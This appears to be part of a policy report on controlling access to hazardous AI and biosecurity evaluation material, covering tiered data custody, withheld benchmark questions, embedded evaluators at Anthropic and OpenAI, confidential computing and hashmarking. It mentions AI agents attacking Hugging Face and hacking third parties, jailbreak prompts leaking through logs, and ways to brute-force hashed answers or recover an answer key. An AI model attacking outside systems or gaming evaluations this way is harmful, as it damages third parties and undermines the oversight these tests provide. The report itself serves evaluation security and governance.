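For each sensitive item, the researchers asked how much publishing it would help an attacker who could already download the same AI tools. This let them restore much of the information they had left out of an earlier draft. They gave the rest to a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which holds it in three tiers. The last column of the table gives the nearest equivalent in a test of an AI safeguard.

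| Tier | Contents | Equivalent for an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Redesigned protein sequences | Disguised harmful prompts |
| Middle | The sequences, with a record of which ones the software flagged | The prompts, with a record of which ones the safeguard missed |
| Highest | The code that produces the sequences | A program that writes new disguised prompts |

The middle tier is more dangerous than the lowest because it pairs the sequences with results showing which ones get through. An attacker with only the sequences would have to guess. The overall detection rates don't show whether any particular sequence gets through, so the paper can include them.

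A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), also uses aliases, identifying the four software providers only by number. Readers can see how widely the products vary but not whose is weakest, which would be useful information to a criminal. However, a DNA company choosing new software can't use the results to pick the best one. The study's supplementary data is also available only through IBBIS.

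### How researchers apply for access

According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, researchers tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the data for, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Approved applicants sign a usage agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS says the reviewers expect to let applicants in unless they find a reason to keep them out. Applicants without a recognizable institution can explain why they don't have one. IBBIS sends rejected applicants a list of reasons and invites them to reply if they think the decision is wrong.

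Under the arrangement, IBBIS can declassify material once the risk has subsided, and a trusted successor would take over if IBBIS had to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and reviews in perpetuity. Most benchmark owners make no such provision, and a private test may disappear if its owner runs out of money, leaving no way to check the results based on it.

Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading journal has formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. Its accounts date from the paper's publication and don't include how many people have applied or how many IBBIS has approved. Without those numbers and typical waiting times, outsiders can't tell whether the process is as generous in practice as Alexanian describes.

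Other organizations use or propose similar checks for biological AI models. On the Biohub platform, researchers must apply to work with restricted keywords or sequences, and Biohub's *Request for Research Access* says approval may take up to 30 days. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes checks that depend on both the model's risk and the kind of access. The scheme has four risk levels, according to the summary in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026). A very low-risk tool might need no checks, while a high-risk one might require documents about the project and oversight by the user's institution. Letting people use a model over the internet is safer than letting them download it, because the developer can monitor their use and withdraw access.

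### Five levels for data about viruses

The Paraphrase team sorted its own files after long discussion. Bloomfield and colleagues want general rules that any laboratory could use to classify new data, so they propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn | Example | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Most biological data | None |
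| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Viral genomes | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Data on which species a virus can infect | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause illness and resist immunity or treatment | Transmission rates for different variants | Approval of each use |
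| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the natural forms | Data on variants with enhanced transmissibility | Screening in advance |

Each level keeps the controls of the levels below it. BDL-1 adds access logs and download limits, BDL-2 adds physical security keys, and the top two levels would also use trusted research environments.

The scheme assumes that the type of data predicts the ability a model will gain from it. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, offers some support. It found that filtering the training data of protein models was an effective and selective safeguard, but the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data.

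This second result could support data controls. If an attacker can restore a missing ability by retraining a model on the missing data, making that data hard to get helps. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that developers could then release models openly with less worry. But their controls would apply only to new data, so an attacker could still retrain a model on data that is already public.

### Why test questions need different levels

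The data levels are for material that trains models, and they would need several changes to work for material that tests them. The quantity of data released would matter much less. A download limit can keep a user from collecting the thousands of measurements usually needed to train a model, but a person may need only one answer from a test, so even a limit of one page of an answer key could be too generous.

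The types of data would also differ. The important distinction in a virus dataset is between sequences and measurements of what they do, while in a test it is between questions, answers, the grading guide and transcripts of models' attempts. A question about a laboratory method might be fit to publish when its grading guide isn't, so one test could need several levels.

Some harmless questions need protection too. Unlike a virus genome, which is just as useful after a million downloads, a test question loses much of its value once a model has trained on it. BDL-0 has no restrictions, so it would be the wrong level for a harmless question that an evaluator wants to reuse.

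Clear rules would be harder to write for questions than for data. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize US policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more dangerous pathogen, because scientists will answer differently. Their own definitions use the same phrase, but they want an expert board to replace it with specifics such as virus families and amounts of data. A list of viruses would not be enough to classify a test, because two questions about the same virus can differ greatly in how much they reveal.

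### Public and withheld questions

Many benchmark owners use a simpler arrangement, publishing some questions and withholding others. MLCommons released all the prompts in its trial safety benchmark but only some of those in its successor, AILuminate. Developers can practice on the released set, while MLCommons uses a hidden set for official results. The Virology Capabilities Test, which contains the troubleshooting questions on which o3 beat most experts, is more restricted, because its creators chose not to post the full set for download.

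Owners withhold questions for two reasons, and each calls for a different split. To find out whether a model has trained on the public questions, an owner should withhold a random selection. The public and withheld parts will then be about equally hard, so a model that has memorized the public part will do noticeably worse on the withheld part. To limit an information hazard, the owner should withhold the most dangerous questions, as Li and colleagues did with WMDP. But dangerous questions may be harder, or a model may refuse more of them, so a lower score on them is poor evidence that the model memorized the public ones.

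An owner with both aims needs to split the questions into three parts. The owner first removes the most dangerous questions, then divides the rest at random into a public set and a reserve. The owner can use the reserve to check whether the public score is inflated, and the dangerous set to check whether that score is a good guide to the knowledge that matters most.

A reserve also becomes less reliable with use, even if nobody sees its questions. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a reserve of 200 questions, and each version has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 85% on average. A developer who reports only that score overstates the model's accuracy by about five points. Owners can prevent this by limiting the number of submissions or by publishing every score.

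### Comparing scores on the two parts

Suppose a model scores 80% on 1,000 public questions and 70% on 200 randomly withheld ones. The gap is 10 points, and its margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. The margin is 6.8 points, so the true gap is probably between 3 and 17 points. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap, and the model may well have seen some of the public questions in training. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small withheld set, so adding public questions would barely reduce it.

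If the owner did not split the questions at random, the withheld ones may be harder. The owner can estimate the difference in difficulty by testing an older model whose training ended before the questions were published. If the older model scores 60% on the public questions and 55% on the withheld ones, about five points of the new model's gap probably reflect difficulty, and the other five might be due to memorization. But this comparison combines the uncertainty in four scores, so the margin of error grows to about 10 points if the two models' errors are unrelated. The remaining five points would then be too weak as evidence to accuse anyone of training on the test.

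Refusals can also produce a gap, because a cautious model will decline more of the withheld questions if they sound more alarming than the public ones. Reporting refusals separately, or testing a version of the model without safeguards, would avoid this problem.

A small gap between scores on the public and withheld questions suggests only that the model wasn't trained on the public questions themselves. A developer could train a model on the papers behind the whole benchmark, which would raise both scores together. If both sets measure knowledge, the model may have learned something real, but the higher scores could also exaggerate what it knows about the rest of the subject.

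### Publishing scores without the questions

An owner who can't publish the questions can still publish each model's result on each question, with a code in place of the text. Suppose models A and B answer the same 100 questions, and A scores 80% while B scores 72%. From the totals alone, the margin of error on the eight-point gap is about 12 points, so the models could easily be equal.

Now suppose the item-by-item results show that both models answered 68 questions correctly, only A answered another 12, and only B answered another 4. The models disagree on 16 questions, and A is right on three-quarters of them. The margin of error shrinks to 7.7 points, so A is probably better. A reader can work this out from the codes alone.

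Item-level scores also show which questions every model now answers correctly and whether two models have the same weaknesses. They don't show whether a question is badly written, whether its official answer is right, or whether it relates to a real threat. A researcher studying them faces much the same limits as one using the masked ULB-Worldline card data.

Withholding the questions takes more care than deleting one column, because their text may also appear in the logs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *h4rm3l* presents results for six models on 48 items from a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The original benchmark restricts access, so the page gives only a code for each item, with a note that the question text can't be redistributed. But the sample answers on the same page come from log files that contain the full jailbreak prompts. Before releasing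 logs, an owner should search them for the questions, including reworded versions, because a model often repeats a question while answering it. The codes should also be arbitrary, since a code that names an organism could give away the subject.

Another approach is to publish a table with the sensitive details removed. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* describes a public database of 1,196 models with information about their safeguards redacted. Readers can still learn that about 23% of the models have open weights, but they can't use the table to find the models with the weakest safeguards.

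### Unequal access

Managed access tends to favor researchers at well-known institutions, whom a committee can easily check. An independent researcher, or one at a small university abroad, may have an equally good reason to see the data but much more trouble proving it. Committees can also be slow and unpredictable. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the data-access committees of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which protect people's genetic records, can take months, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that are difficult or impossible to appeal.

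They would guarantee researchers a fast decision and an appeal to a neutral body. IBBIS partly meets this standard by promising to explain its refusals, but a rejected applicant can only ask IBBIS itself to reconsider. Evaluators could reduce disputes by publishing enough safe material that most people never need to apply.

Managed access also puts a greater burden on the people who share data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, written by an academic who sits on promotion committees, points out that universities reward researchers for open code and open models. They rarely give credit for a restricted release, which costs money to run for years. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the US Congress pay for a shared secure platform, with user fees covering its running costs. The biosecurity organization NTI plans to build a platform to demonstrate how managed access could work. Shared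 platforms would help with the costs, but universities would still have to change how they evaluate researchers.

### Delays in an emergency

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) considers what would have happened if the data levels had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus enters human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such results to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, and even the genome would have been BDL-1 by the definitions in the table above.

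Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during an outbreak. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a version of the proposal for *Science*, they suggest that expert panels could make such exceptions. However, a panel would have to act before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and perhaps before its members had ever met. An automatic exception would be safer. For example, the restrictions could lapse as soon as a health authority reported an unknown virus spreading between people, and a panel could restore them later if the alarm proved false. This would sometimes expose data that turned out to be dangerous, but delay does the most harm in the early weeks of a pandemic.

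The objection has less force for AI tests, because few people urgently need to see the test questions. The exception is a newly discovered hole in a safeguard, because other developers may need to check their own systems for it within days. The Paraphrase team faced this problem and gave the software makers its test sequences privately, long before it decided what to tell everyone else. AI developers could agree in advance on who should receive such examples, so that they don't have to set up a committee during an emergency.

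### Leaks

Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking a test in a given year (an invented figure), a test shared with 10 recipients has about a 10% chance of leaking that year, and a test shared with 100 has about a 63% chance.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest tracing leaks with watermarks, which are small hidden differences between each user's copy of the data. A test's owner could word a few questions differently in each copy. However, watermarks are difficult to preserve when someone edits the data, and a leaker could paraphrase every question. Watermarks must also be hard to fake, or one recipient could frame another.

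They also propose decoys, which are fake records that no legitimate user should need. An evaluator could adapt the idea to catch models trained on a leaked test. Suppose a multiple-choice test includes ten nonsense questions with four options each, and the owner picks the "correct" answers at random. A model not trained on the answer key would have about a 1 in 2,400 chance of matching eight or more. The owner would leave these questions out of the score and would have to keep them secret from honest recipients, who might otherwise report them as mistakes.

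The ability to trace a leak may deter recipients from sharing the questions, but it can't make leaked questions secret again. The number of recipients should therefore depend on how much harm a leak would do. For a grading guide to a dangerous procedure, it may be safest to give no copies to outsiders.

### Owners who judge their own tests

The owner of a private test usually decides what to withhold, who may see it and what the scores mean. An owner could withhold embarrassing results by calling them hazardous, and outsiders would find it hard to challenge that decision without seeing the material.

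Moving the material to another organization helps, because the owner can no longer turn down a critic's request. But IBBIS is not fully independent of the Paraphrase Project. Alexanian is an author of both papers, and Microsoft paid for the endowment. Some of the other authors work for companies that make or use screening software. These connections probably improved the study, since few outsiders know the software as well, and Microsoft had reason to want a custodian that understood the hazard. They would still be awkward if a critic requested the data to show that the patches worked less well than the paper reported.

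Bloomfield and colleagues say that whoever enforces data rules should not be hostile to scientists or fund them. They recommend an independent board whose rules would also apply to private companies. Many existing US research rules apply only to institutions that take government money, which would leave out most leading AI developers.

DNA screening already has an outside tester. Beal, Carter and colleagues (2022) found in *Workshop Report* that the field had no shared materials or methods for testing screening software. In August 2025 the US standards agency, NIST, began monthly tests with IBBIS and two other organizations. Regular tests by a public body can show whether a product still works after the threats have changed, and the product's maker doesn't choose what is tested.

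## Testing a model without handing over the questions

An owner who shares a dangerous test has to trust every recipient, so some owners share it with nobody. Those owners still need a model to answer the questions, and developers are just as reluctant to share their models, because anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model for free and train away its safeguards. The two sides can run the model on the test owner's system, send evaluators to the developer, or put the model and the questions in a computer that neither side can look inside.

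| Where the test runs | What the test's owner must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's secure system | That the model supplied is the one the public uses | That the owner won't copy or misuse the model |
| The developer's offices or servers | That the developer won't keep the questions or train on them | That the evaluators won't leak company secrets |
| Protected hardware | The chip's maker and the program that runs the test | The chip's maker and the program that runs the test |

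### Claude in a Top Secret system

The NNSA, whose risk indicators later shaped Anthropic's nuclear classifier, couldn't type classified questions into a public chatbot, so Anthropic supplied Claude in a Top Secret environment with help from Amazon Web Services. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, the agency began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to develop weapons. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model, one of the most capable available, in such an environment.

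This arrangement protects the questions well, but it makes the results hard to share. Anthropic did not disclose the findings, although it planned to give them to scientific laboratories and other organizations to help them run their own tests. Even a short summary could be sensitive, because reporting that a model got a design detail right would confirm that detail.

The tests were also slow compared with the pace of model releases. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and the agency's pilot, which had moved on to that model, was due to run until February 2025. Results that arrive after release can't inform the decision to release the model they tested, though they can help improve the safeguards on the next one.

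A copy of a model may also behave differently from the product people use, which comes with search tools, misuse classifiers and other software. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, warns that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of this software. She also says that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

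### The Five Safes in health research

Health researchers use a more open version of this arrangement. In a trusted research environment, they send their code to the patients' records and receive only results that staff have checked. Bloomfield and colleagues cite examples including OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. They conclude that the approach works on a large scale and keeps the data useful, though these systems haven't hosted large AI training runs. That limitation matters less for evaluation, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one.

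Most of these environments follow a set of rules called the Five Safes. The last column of the table lists ways an evaluator could adapt them.

| Rule | Health research | Misuse evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe people | Researchers prove their identity, complete training and sign a contract | The same, for anyone who submits a model or code |
| Safe projects | Each study needs approval | Each test needs a stated purpose and a limit on the number of runs |
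| Safe data | Researchers get only the variables they need, with codes in place of names | The system loads only the questions needed and stores the grading guide separately |
| Safe settings | Isolated computers accept no incoming internet connections | The same, with enough processors to run the model |
| Safe outputs | Staff check results for personal information | Staff also check for questions, answers and dangerous details |

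Checking outputs is probably the hardest part of an AI test, because a model may repeat the questions in its answers. A total score on 200 questions has only 201 possible values, so it carries less than eight bits of information, or about one letter of text. A list showing which answers were right carries at most 200 bits, or 25 letters. But the transcript of one long answer can contain a whole question and its solution. The owner of the questions could therefore release scores quite freely but transcripts only rarely.

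Some health systems keep a public log of every job researchers run on the real data. With a similar log, anyone could see whether a developer had run a test 20 times and reported only the best score. The owner could also publish a harmless practice test in the same format, so developers could fix errors in their code before running it on the real questions.

### METR's access to Anthropic

If a developer won't let its model leave its servers, the evaluator can send the model questions over the internet. The evaluator keeps the answer key, so the developer can record the questions and the model's answers but doesn't learn which answers are right. However, the evaluator sees little beyond those answers. Embedded evaluators see much more because they work inside the company.

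In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. METR can study that material and publish its conclusions.

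The new terms give METR more freedom to publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic made no redactions. EconoTimes reports that under the October terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls into those categories.

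Redaction can still leave readers with little to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR shared its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was still allowed to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

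Deeper access may lead to more redaction, because evaluators rely on more sensitive evidence. Earlier in the year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The two reports cover different subjects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

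Anthropic said the redactions in the October assessment were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. Commercial secrets like these may become safe to publish much sooner than information withheld to prevent misuse. Evaluators could label each redaction with its reason so that readers know which ones to ask about again later.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published that November, announced pilots with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

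Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe narrower access than METR has at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes more of Apollo's terms. The table compares the three arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
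| Access | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records | A few models and selected tests and transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, with no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redaction | Predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

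OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, which gives it time to fix a flaw in a safeguard but could keep bad results from the public until after a model's release. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one group outside the company's management will see anything withheld from the public.

Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are also restricted. It can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators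 find their blind spots. She also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and thinks the assessors are credible, but says the terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

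Apollo and OpenAI were already disagreeing in early December about what their agreement covered. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterization. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The dispute is public partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers might have seen only a vague report and blamed Apollo.

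These pilots mostly examine whether models might act against their developers' wishes, so the assessors don't need to bring in questions about weapons. Transluce can run some of its own tests, but OpenAI supplies the devices and computing power. A misuse evaluator with dangerous questions would therefore also need a written promise that the developer won't read, keep or train on the questions, and some way to check that the promise is kept.

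### Evaluators compared with bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of resident bank examiners, government officials who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of them.

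Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank examiner's authority, because Anthropic can end METR's access, while a bank can't send its examiner home after a critical report. METR's work still has value. It has already published a review finding that an Anthropic report didn't support its own conclusion. But a company is most likely to withdraw access when the findings would be most damaging, and only a law or a binding contract could reliably prevent that.

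Money can also affect independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. It acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see. Anthropic plans to propose ways for governments to support them by December 15, 2026.

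Developers have to trust evaluators too. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

Evaluators need such precautions because they are targets too. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that let them run public AI models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. OpenAI's autonomous systems have attacked Hugging Face, so owners must also secure answer keys against the models under test. METR (2026) has since scanned its own evaluations for agents hacking third parties and has found none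 so far.

### Running a test in protected hardware

A developer and a test's owner who don't trust each other could use confidential computing. This relies on chips that encrypt part of a computer's memory, so that even the people who run the computer can't read it while a program is working. A test could proceed as follows:

1. The two sides agree on a program that gives the model the questions, grades its answers and releases only the score.
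2. The chip loads the program into protected memory and signs a digital fingerprint of it. Both sides check that the fingerprint matches the program they agreed on, a step called attestation.
3. The developer sends the model and the owner sends the questions and answers, all encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

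Neither side has to show its secrets to the other, but a flaw in the chip or the program could expose them. Attestation proves only which program ran, so the developer could submit a weaker model than the one it sells, and the score would still look genuine. To guard against this, the program could also release a fingerprint of the model, but the developer would then have to prove that its public service runs a model with the same fingerprint.

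Bloomfield and colleagues warn that confidential computing adds cost and complexity and needs specialized hardware that most academic researchers can't easily get. They also doubt that it can keep data hidden throughout a research project, a problem they call unsolved and perhaps impossible. Keeping data hidden during a fixed test should be easier, because both sides can agree on every calculation in advance, while researchers usually need to look at their data and change their methods as they go.

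But a low score alone doesn't show whether the model lacked the knowledge, refused to answer or used a format that the grading program couldn't read. To help explain the score, the program could send the transcripts to the test's owner, who already knows the questions. The developer might object if the transcripts included the model's raw reasoning. Transluce had to negotiate access before it could see such reasoning at OpenAI.

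### Publishing answers that nobody can read

All of these arrangements need the owner and the developer to cooperate each time. A protocol called hashmarking would let developers test their own models without contacting the owner. The owner would publish the questions with scrambled answers, which nobody could read directly but anyone could use to check a model's answers.

The scrambling uses a hash function, which turns any text into a string of characters that can't be converted back into the text. The same text always gives the same string, but a tiny change gives a completely different one. With the common function SHA-256, "hello" becomes a string that starts with 2cf24dba, while "Hello" becomes one that starts with 185f8db3. Websites store passwords this way so they can check whether a password is correct without keeping a readable copy.

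To create a hashmark, several experts write questions and hash their answers. A coordinator sends each expert the other experts' questions, and the experts hash their answers to those too. The coordinator compares the hashes without seeing the answers and keeps only the questions on which enough experts agree. A developer then hashes the model's answer to each published question and looks for a match. Each hash includes the text of the question, which stops an attacker from preparing one list of hashed answers and using it on every question.

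An attacker can still guess the answers. At 0.1 seconds per guess, trying a million possible answers takes about 28 hours, but trying a shortlist of 100 takes only 10 seconds. Hash functions can be made slower, and the settings suggested in the hashmarking proposal take about a minute per guess on one processor core.

| Possible answers | At 0.1 seconds per guess | At one minute per guess |
|---|---|---|
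| 4 | 0.4 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 100 | 10 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 1.9 years |

These times are for one core. An attacker with 1,000 cores could try a million answers in about 17 hours, even at the slower speed. Banks would have the same problem if they published hashed card numbers. Someone who knew the first six and last four digits of a 16-digit number would have a million possibilities left, and the standard check for mistyped numbers would rule out all but 100,000. Trying all of those at 0.1 seconds each would take less than three hours.

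Hashmarking therefore can't protect yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions, including everything in WMDP. It also fails when the answer comes from a short list, such as the known pathogens in a family, or is a number within a narrow range. Open-ended questions don't work either, because two correct descriptions of a laboratory method will almost never match word for word. That leaves questions with a single exact answer that is hard to guess, such as the structure of an obscure chemical in a standard notation.

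Even those answers become easier to guess as language models improve, so an answer that was safe when its hash was published may be exposed later. An attacker could ask a model the same question 100 times and hash each different reply. One correct reply would reveal the answer, because its hash would match the published one.

Keeping the hashes on a private server and reporting only total scores wouldn't fully solve this. If the test had 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, an attacker could change one answer at a time, see whether the total rose or fell, and work out the whole answer key in at most 401 submissions. The owner would therefore need to limit how often each person could submit.

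Hashmarking also leaves the questions public, so it can't be used when a question is itself an information hazard. It doesn't prove that a developer reported its score honestly, either. A company could claim that its model failed a test it had passed, or never run the test. Cryptographers have methods for proving that a calculation was done correctly without revealing its inputs. These might eventually let a developer prove its score, but the hashmarking proposal describes this as speculative.
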